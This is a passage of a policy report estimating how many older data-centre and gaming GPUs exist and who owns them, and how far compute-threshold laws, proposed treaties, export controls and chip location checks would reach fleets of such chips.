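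Cost may be a greater obstacle than engineering. Rahman estimated in May 2026 that 10^26 FLOP of training over the internet would cost billions of dollars, compared with $207 million to rent H100s for the same work. Epoch AI expects large AI companies to keep building data centres, which are more efficient, and to leave internet training to smaller organisations.

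## How many older and gaming chips exist, and who could gather them

A fleet of 103,000 A100s, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, has the same peak throughput as 32,500 H100s. In late 2025, Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s across the main chip makers, so the fleet came to 0.2% of the total. Epoch AI has since estimated sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, with about 16 million running.

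The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the A100 fleet would make up less than 0.1% of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped as much computing capacity as the A100 fleet every day and a half (own calculations).

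Most of this computing power is in new chips. The supply of older ones depends on how many Nvidia sold, how many still work and who owns them.

### How many Nvidia sold

Nvidia does not publish sales figures for each chip, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue. It takes the revenue from AI computing hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. For the A100, it assumes a price of $10,000 to $15,000.

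This method gives about 896,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s (the version for China) between February 2022 and the end of 2023, based on our sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Adding up the low and high ends of the quarterly ranges gives 0.8 to 1.3 million for both chips together.

The count leaves out the A100's first year and a half on sale. Nvidia's filings show about $16 billion of data-centre revenue from May 2020 to January 2022, slightly more than the $15 billion of the following fiscal year, when it sold about 760,000 A100s and A800s. The same number of chips per dollar of revenue would give about 820,000 for the earlier period, but some of that revenue came from V100s and smaller chips, so a range of 400,000 to 800,000 seems reasonable. Nvidia therefore sold between 1.2 and 2.1 million A100s and A800s in total, with a middle estimate of 1.6 million (own calculations).

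Using an older model, Epoch AI arrived at a much higher figure in early 2025. It estimated that chips of the A100's generation could perform 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, which equals 2.6 million A100s (own calculation). Epoch AI had assumed that chip prices fall by 30% a year, so an A100 would have cost about half its original price by 2022, and the same revenue would imply twice as many sold. The newer model uses reported prices and is probably more accurate.

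Only the older model covers the V100. It implies that about 880,000 V100s were in use at the peak in 2021 and 650,000 at the end of 2024 (own calculations). If the model overstated V100s as much as it seems to have overstated A100s, the real figures would be about a third lower.

### How many still work

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database does not subtract retired chips, and describes their lifetimes as "a matter of controversy". The older model does subtract them, using an average life of five years and a standard deviation of a year and a half as a compromise between two records. GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, failed once every 2.9 years on average, while Meta's H100s failed at a rate of about once every nine years during the training of Llama 3.1. Many of those failures were repairable, so the chips probably lasted longer than those intervals.

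The next table applies average lives of three, five and nine years to the estimated sales in each period (own calculations). It treats the peak number of V100s in use as the number sold.

| Chip | Sold | Left in December 2026, 3-year life | 5-year life | 9-year life | Needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 1.6 million | 260,000 | 920,000 | 1.6 million | 103,000 |
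| V100 | 880,000 | Under 10,000 | 100,000 | 760,000 | 257,000 |

Even with a three-year average life, enough A100s would remain for two such fleets. The supply of V100s is more doubtful, because a five-year average life would leave too few for one. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need 1.03 million A100s, more than the middle estimate of how many survive. Spreading the same run over a year would reduce the need to about 254,000, which is still more than a quarter of that estimate.

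Physical wear probably removes few chips. At the rate Delta's operators replaced A100s, a fleet would lose about 2% in six years (own calculation). Owners mostly retire chips because newer ones would earn them more from the same space and electricity. A data centre that cannot get a larger power connection therefore has a good reason to replace its A100s.

How soon this happens is disputed, partly because it affects how profitable AI companies look. A company that spreads a chip's cost over six years reports higher profits at first than one that spreads it over three. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of overstating their earnings by spreading costs over too many years, and argued that AI chips become outdated in two or three. The companies had already changed their own assumptions in opposite directions at the start of 2025, when Amazon cut the assumed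 life of some of its servers from six years to five and Meta raised its figure to five and a half.

Events in 2026, including CoreWeave's contract to lease out A100s into 2029, suggest that GPUs will stay in use longer. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023, but will retire nothing in 2026 because demand for older GPUs remains strong.

Epoch AI's figure of a 30% annual fall in prices matches anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s resold for about half their original price two years after release. At that rate, an A100 that cost $12,000 in 2022 would be worth about $2,900 in 2026, and 103,000 of them about $300 million. But at the rents of $0.80 to $1.50 an hour used earlier, a buyer would earn back the purchase price in 80 to 150 days, before paying for electricity and space (own calculations). No owner who could find renters would sell so cheaply,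 so the shortage has probably kept prices well above this trend.

### Who owns the A100s and V100s

Collecting 103,000 A100s would require combining many clusters. The table lists some of the largest known ones, with the time each would need to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation (own calculations). The Fire-Flyer 2 estimate uses speeds that High-Flyer measured.

| Cluster | Owner | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
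|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's reported cluster | Microsoft | About 25,000 A100s | 12 months |
| RSC-1 and RSC-2 combined | Meta | About 24,000 A100s | 13 months |
| Leonardo | CINECA, an Italian computing centre | 13,824 custom A100s | 22 months |
| Fire-Flyer 2 | High-Flyer | 10,000 A100s | 3 to 4 years |
| Summit, shut down in 2024 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 27,648 V100s | 2.3 years |
| Sierra | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 17,280 V100s | 3.7 years |

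Only GPT-4's cluster could have reached 10^26 FLOP in about a year, and it may no longer exist in that form. Meta could have come close by joining its two clusters. None of the V100 machines could have done it in under two years.

These lists are far from complete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts only 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, fewer than the GPT-4 and Meta clusters in the table would have together. Those 41,208 chips are about 3% of the A100s and A800s that Nvidia sold (own calculation), so no public list records where most of them are.

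The big cloud companies probably own a large share. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. If those shares also held in 2022 and 2023, Microsoft would have bought about 190,000 A100s in that period, Meta 100,000, and Amazon and Google 70,000 each (own calculations). Microsoft would then have enough chips for a 90-day run, and any of the four would have the 25,400 needed for a year-long run. They would first have to take the chips from customers and, in most cases, move them and build a new network.

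Those four US companies have no need to do so. They and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, nearly all of it in newer chips. An organiser without access to newer chips would have to buy A100s from them or from the many smaller cloud companies. Buying one server at a time would take thousands of purchases.

### China's A100s and A800s

A large fleet of A100s is most likely to matter in China, because US export controls have limited its access to newer chips since October 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls. Epoch AI puts China's share of A100 sales in those years at 10% to 20%. Nvidia had sold 1.0 to 1.4 million A100s by then, which implies that China bought 100,000 to 280,000 (own calculation), consistent with ChinaTalk's estimate.

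Nvidia then designed the A800 to comply with the rules. It does arithmetic as fast as the A100, but Nvidia cut its NVLink speed from 600 to 400 GB/s. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 before the US banned these sales in October 2023.

Together, these total about 319,000 chips, three times the number needed to finish the run in 90 days. If the chips last five years on average, about 185,000 would still be in use in December 2026 (own calculation). China therefore probably has enough A100-class chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but they belong to many owners. High-Flyer's cluster and the 12,288 GPUs in ByteDance's tests together make up only 7% of the 319,000. A government could order companies to pool their chips, but this would interrupt the work those chips were already doing.

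Such an order would make little sense while better chips are available. Before the October 2023 ban, Chinese customers also bought about 116,000 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. That is more than three times as many as the 90-day run would need. Huawei's Ascend chips add roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents at their rated performance, though ChinaTalk doubts that they achieve it. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and that more than a third of this is rented from data centres abroad. The A100s and A800s make up less than 4% of the total (own calculation).

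### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has brought far more computing power into China than the fleet of 103,000 A100s would provide, but mostly in newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers delivered between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk estimates about 452,000, with a range of 193,500 to 1.3 million. Even the low end of ChinaTalk's range equals six such fleets (own calculation).

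For 2024, ChinaTalk relies on an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000, from CNAS, a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk assumes that nearly all were H100s or H200s, because smugglers have a strong incentive to carry the best chips. For 2025, it ran a simulation that combined assumptions about demand with reported cases. News of a single large case raised the median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, so the estimate is rough.

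US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. If the servers held B200s and cost $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, $500 million would buy 10,000 to 11,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy more than 50,000. About 14,300 B200s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days (own calculations).

Documented cases involving older chips are much smaller. In November 2025, the US Justice Department charged four people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China, including 400 A100s, which is 0.4% of the 90-day fleet. In August 2025, it charged two people in California over shipments that included H100s and RTX 4090s. The wider estimates may also include some A100s, since Epoch AI cites research by Grunewald and Fist that gives only a combined figure of over 100,000 A100s and H100s for 2024.

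Smugglers prefer newer chips because a B200 does as much 16-bit arithmetic as seven A100s, while the risk of smuggling each server is much the same. Smuggling 103,000 A100s would mean hiding about 12,900 eight-chip servers, compared with about 1,800 for B200s with the same total computing power (own calculation). Smuggled chips of any age also come without Nvidia's support, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well their owners can repair large clusters without it.

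### Gaming cards

Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its counts, and Nvidia does not report sales by model, so any estimate is rough. In early 2025, about 1% of the computers in the monthly hardware survey by Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, had an RTX 4090, and about half as many had an RTX 3090. Steam reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, which suggests that at least 1.3 million RTX 4090s and 650,000 RTX 3090s exist.

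There could be 2 million RTX 4090s or more, because Steam has grown since 2021 and the survey misses most cards in servers. As a check, 1.3 million cards at the launch price of $1,599 come to $2.1 billion. That is about a tenth of Nvidia's gaming revenue in the two fiscal years to January 2025 (own calculations), a plausible share for its most expensive gaming card.

A fleet of 195,000 RTX 4090s would take 10% to 15% of those in existence, and 450,000 RTX 3090s would take most of the supply. Nearly all of these cards belong to individuals who own only one. It would be easier to buy new cards in bulk, as the Chinese workshops that rebuild RTX 5090s apparently do.

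People have run far larger numbers of gaming cards for a single purpose. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid "miners" to guess numbers that solved a puzzle. To check one guess, a card had to read about 8 KB from scattered places in a table of roughly 5 GB, so its speed depended mainly on its memory bandwidth. An RTX 3090 reads 936 GB a second, enough for about 114 million guesses. Shortly before mining ended, the whole network made about 900 trillion guesses a second, as many as 7.9 million RTX 3090s could make, or about 16 million mid-range cards with half the bandwidth (own calculations). Purpose-built mining machines made some of the guesses, so the true number of gaming cards was lower, but it was probably still in the millions.

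On this measure, the 450,000 RTX 3090s needed for 10^26 FLOP would have been about 6% of the network. But the miners' cards never had to work together. Each card kept its own copy of the table and tried different numbers. It needed only a few hundred bytes of new data about every 13 seconds, and sent back a short message when it found a good answer. If a card failed, the others kept working. By contrast, each RTX 4090 in the example training run would have to send about 6 gigabits per second just to average gradients.

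Miners therefore often attached each card through a single PCIe lane instead of the usual 16, used cheap processors with little main memory, and relied on ordinary internet connections. Many of the cards were AMD models or older Nvidia ones without the circuits for fast 16-bit matrix arithmetic. To train a large model, the owners would have had to keep only the suitable cards and replace almost everything around them.

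When Ethereum stopped using miners, many of them sold their cards. CoreWeave, which started as an Ethereum miner, had already begun to rent out GPUs for other work. According to Epoch AI, it had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, a mix of gaming, workstation and data-centre models that probably included A100s. Epoch AI assumes that every GPU CoreWeave added in the following year was an H100.

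## Which rules would reach a fleet of older or gaming chips

A government can apply an AI rule to the finished model, the cluster that trains it, the export of each chip, or a function built into the chip. Rules on models apply in full to those trained on older or gaming chips. Rules that require a built-in function are the hardest to apply to these chips, because owners mostly cannot add the function to chips they already have.

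### Laws that count training compute

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. None of these laws mentions the type of chip, so the same thresholds apply to models trained on V100s and H100s. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. A developer who used A100s for 7 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and scattered gaming cards for another 4 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would exceed SB 53's threshold.

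Clark notes that the EU law requires developers of such models to assess and reduce risks, run up-to-date tests, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A new company that rented A100s for a few hundred million dollars could have less revenue than that.

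These laws rely largely on developers to report themselves, and they bind only developers within their jurisdiction. Regulators can fine a company that sells its model in Europe or California, so it has good reason to comply. A foreign government that trains a model for its own use has no such reason, and a law on models does not help regulators notice its fleet of chips.

### Thresholds for clusters

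A rule that requires companies to report clusters can reveal a fleet before it trains anything. The US order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster in one data centre with links faster than 100 Gb/s and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. The fleets in this report fall below that threshold, so their developers would have had to report the model but not the machines. A fleet that performs 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation has a combined peak throughput of about 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, whatever chips it uses. A cluster exactly at the threshold would finish the same run in 29 days (own calculations).

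The order did not specify a number format, which matters for gaming cards. In 16-bit arithmetic, 195,000 RTX 4090s are well below the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At their 8-bit rating of 661 trillion operations per second each, they exceed it, with a total of 1.3 × 10^20 (own calculation).

Proposed treaties set much lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name thresholds. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would license computing power above 10^17 FLOP/s and ban it above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would license it above 10^18 and ban it above 10^20. It would also require custodians of AI hardware to report how much computation the hardware performs to a national and an international agency. A fleet with a peak of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would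 need a licence under Aguirre's plan and would be illegal under *A Narrow Path*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits of the four. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Governments would also have to register every set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. A set can be chips in one place, chips in different servers linked at more than 25 Gb/s in total, or chips anywhere that work together on one job, which would cover training over the internet. The definition may also include hardware that was not designed for AI "but can be effectively repurposed", so gaming cards would probably count.

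The table shows the largest number of 80 GB A100s or 32 GB V100s that stays within each limit (own calculations).

| Limit | A100 | V100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of 16 H100s (1,280 GB) | 16 | 40 | 53 |
| Speed of 16 H100s (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | 50 | 126 | 95 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 320 | 800 | 610 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 3,200 | 8,000 | 6,100 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 32,000 | 80,000 | 61,000 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 320,000 | 800,000 | 610,000 |

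The memory limit allows less computing power from older and gaming chips than from H100s, because they have more memory relative to their speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 unregistered H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. The 16 A100s or 40 V100s that the limit allows would need almost 13 years at the same utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation).

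A limit this low would also cover many harmless owners. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But 54 RTX 4090s cost only about $86,000 at their launch price (own calculation), so an animation studio, a university laboratory or a large gaming café might have to register.

Each government would have 120 days to compile a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Broken and retired chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell their parts without permission. These provisions would extend the treaty to V100s taken out of old supercomputers and to workshops that rebuild gaming cards.

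### Export controls

US export controls measure each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. This puts different number formats on the same scale, so an A100 has a TPP of 4,992 whether it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Speeds that depend on sparsity do not count.

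The main threshold is 4,800. When the US introduced it in October 2022, the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, which exempted the A800. The US dropped that condition a year later. The table applies the current formula to each chip (own calculations, rounded).

| Chip | Highest rated 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
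| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | No |
| RTX 3090 | 142 | 2,270 | No |
| A100, A800 | 312 | 4,990 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 5,290 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 419 | 6,700 | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | Yes |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Yes |

For gaming cards, the formula uses the speed with 16-bit running totals, which is twice the speed relevant to training. With 32-bit totals, the RTX 4090 would score only 2,640 and the RTX 5090 about 3,360, both below the threshold of 4,800 (own calculations). After the 2023 rule, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, which is about 11% slower than the RTX 4090 and scores just under the threshold. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 220,000 of these cards, compared with 195,000 RTX 4090s (own calculation).

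A second test applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. It divides TPP by the chip's area, to stop buyers from simply combining many small, efficient chips. The V100's TPP is too low for its area to be restricted under this test. The RTX 3090's is high enough, but the rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that the maker does not design or market for data centres.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department also replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and moderate memory bandwidth. Every chip in the table except the B200 is below that TPP limit. An exporter still needs a licence for the A100, but has a better chance of getting one.

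TPP measures the performance of a single chip, so it doesn't reflect the size of a fleet. The 257,000 V100s that could finish the run in 90 days have the same total performance as the 103,000 A100s, yet no single V100 comes close to the threshold. Another rule from 2022 partly addresses this. It requires a licence for many less advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that reaches 10^17 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. About 12,800 V100s would reach that speed (own calculation). The fleet of 257,000 has about 20 times as many, so it would qualify if its owner kept it in one place.

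Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. They do not cover the roughly 319,000 A100s and A800s that Chinese customers bought legally before the bans, or any chip that stays in the United States.

### Checking chips that are already in use

A hardware-enabled mechanism could verify a chip's location, record its work, or stop it from running without a licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Only one relies on security features that manufacturers have to build into the chip. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired afterwards, so owners might have to replace insecure chips. One such security feature, Confidential Computing, lets outsiders test a model without seeing it. Nvidia introduced it with the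 H100's generation, so the older V100s and A100s do not have it.

Two other methods use separate devices, which owners could fit to existing servers. A network tap records samples of the data chips exchange, and a sensor measures something like power draw. Inspectors then check whether the records match the work the owner declared. An accurate check might take one device per chip, which would mean 257,000 devices for the V100 fleet. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The most thorough network taps would require redesigning the hardware around the chip.

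The last three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They do not depend on the type of chip, and they may work better for an old fleet because it needs more servers, technicians and repairs than a new one for the same amount of training.

Taps and sensors are useful only where inspectors know there are chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They say that existing chips "would be a challenge" for this approach, though inspectors could perhaps locate many of them and identify their owners retroactively.

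Scher and colleagues go further and would require nearly all AI chips to be in declared facilities, because they see no other reliable way to monitor today's hardware. They cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues at CNAS that on-chip mechanisms able to resist a capable state acting covertly would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available within months. Over a year later, Scher and colleagues saw little progress and thought development would still take two to five years. They expect that adding the mechanisms to old chips would take another one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. A mechanism delivered as a firmware update would also work only if the chip's owner installed it.

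### Location checks in the United States

The simplest mechanism verifies a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must come from less than 1,000 km away (own calculation). This check is unreliable for a chip without a well-protected key, because another device could have sent the reply.

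*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended this method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It found the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expected the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warned that the method's significant shortcomings had received too little attention.

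The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate would probably add it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 12 November, the location mandate was still only being considered for the Senate's version (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

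The chip industry's trade association had called the mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reports that Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it.

The bill would do little about older chips. Legis1 describes a location-check requirement that starts 180 days after the bill becomes law and applies before a chip leaves the country. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) allows a year and also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Under that version, a used A100 sold from one company to another in Malaysia might need a location check, but one that stays with its present owner would not. The bill as introduced covered only chips already subject to export controls, which leaves out the V100.

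Nvidia has started some checks that no law requires. At the end of November 2026, it announced that AI-focused cloud companies ("neoclouds") outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that the Commerce Department can audit them. This gives Nvidia some influence over companies that want to keep buying its chips, but much less over the owner of a second-hand fleet.

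### Whether to leave older chips out

Many plans for AI governance deliberately leave out older and gaming chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and older chips without built-in security from their analysis, and leave open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. Baker and colleagues focus on computing power equal to thousands of high-end chips, because checking smaller amounts could mean intruding on consumer hardware. A fleet of 195,000 RTX 4090s equals 32,500 H100s, so it would fall within that scope if it had one owner, but not if the cards were in 195,000 homes with separate owners.

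The main argument for leaving older chips out of the rules is that they are a small and shrinking share of the world's computing power. The A100 fleet needed for 10^26 FLOP makes up less than 0.1% of that total. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even if the training is spread across several sites. A government could monitor those companies through their chip purchases and cloud providers' records. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because new training methods change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce the advantage of having more of it.

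Scher and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model, 103,000 unmonitored A100s are just as dangerous in a world with 50 million H100-equivalents as in a world with one million. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the US and China would each suspect the other of leaving chips undeclared.

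Their argument is stronger for an agreement that stops everyone at a fixed level than for a law that tries to track the most advanced models. If a treaty bans certain models altogether, one overlooked fleet could defeat its purpose. A regulator concerned with the frontier can accept that an old fleet will match last year's models, as long as the regulator has used the time to prepare. Baker and colleagues take roughly this view. They think that no agreement can permanently prevent a capability from spreading, and that oversight of the most advanced models gives societies time to build defences.

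The gap is less serious at 10^26 FLOP because such large fleets are easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW. In the test behind that figure, a program recognised every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They caution that the figure comes from a single analysis and that they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites, even large ones. Still, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on older or gaming chips would draw at least 88 MW, and a year-long run on A100s would draw about 22 MW. Old chips are easier to find than new ones of the same total speed because they use more electricity.

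### Better methods and lower thresholds

Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train at the end of 2026 could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which 11,400 A100s could perform in 90 days (own calculation).

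Old chips would also retire in the meantime, but probably not fast enough to offset the fall in the compute needed for the same capability. If that compute falls by two-thirds each year, the number of possible fleets grows unless at least two-thirds of the remaining chips retire each year. The middle estimate of 920,000 surviving A100s and A800s is enough for nine fleets today. If half of them retired each year, the 230,000 left at the end of 2028 would be enough for 20 (own calculations). That increase would raise the risk if the capability is dangerous.

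Old chips may benefit less than this from new methods. Some recent progress depends on 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which A100s and V100s cannot use for training, and developers increasingly write their software for newer hardware. A single breakthrough could also have a larger effect than the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

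A lower legal threshold likewise reduces the number of chips needed to reach it. The next table shows how many chips a 90-day run would need at 40% utilisation (own calculations).

| Threshold | Where it appears | A100s | V100s | RTX 4090s | Power for the A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 103,000 | 257,000 | 195,000 | 88 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 10,300 | 25,700 | 19,500 | 9 MW |
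| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty | 1,030 | 2,570 | 1,950 | 0.9 MW |
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval in the same treaty | 10 | 26 | 20 | 0.01 MW |

A single owner's cluster would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could finish it in about three months and Sierra's V100s in about four and a half. At the slower speeds that High-Flyer measured, its cluster would take four to five months (own calculations). Both machines are well known, and a register of large clusters would easily include them. In 2024, Clark predicted that the EU's threshold would apply to far more companies than its drafters expected, partly because many of them could already afford a run of this size.

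At 10^24 FLOP, the engineering problems that make large fleets of older chips impractical mostly disappear. The model would have about 91 billion parameters, and its full training state would fit on 18 A100s or 61 RTX 4090s. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, 1,030 A100s would have a failure only about every 29 hours. The 400 A100s in the November 2025 smuggling case would be negligible for a 10^26 FLOP run, but they could reach 10^24 FLOP in under eight months (own calculations).

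Fleets of this size draw only 1 or 2 MW, which also makes them much harder to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared sites is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as thresholds drop, while monitoring known sites and tracking new chips remain practical for longer. A treaty at 10^24 FLOP would therefore depend on sales records, compulsory registration, whistleblowers and inspections, and would have to include A100s and V100s from the beginning. Governments could compile this register more easily while large cloud companies still own most A100s than after those companies have resold them.

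Gaming cards are harder to register because millions of people own one or two. Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it wrong to try. This is one reason their treaty also restricts research into better training methods.

A rule on networking equipment would avoid some of this intrusion. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory bandwidth and the links inside servers. The same reasoning applies to the links between servers. A fleet of RTX 5090s needs 25,500 fast network cards, which gamers do not buy, so large orders from anyone but a data-centre operator would stand out. The 1,950 RTX 4090s needed for a 10^24 FLOP run would require only about 240 such cards (own calculation), which is an ordinary order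 for a small company.
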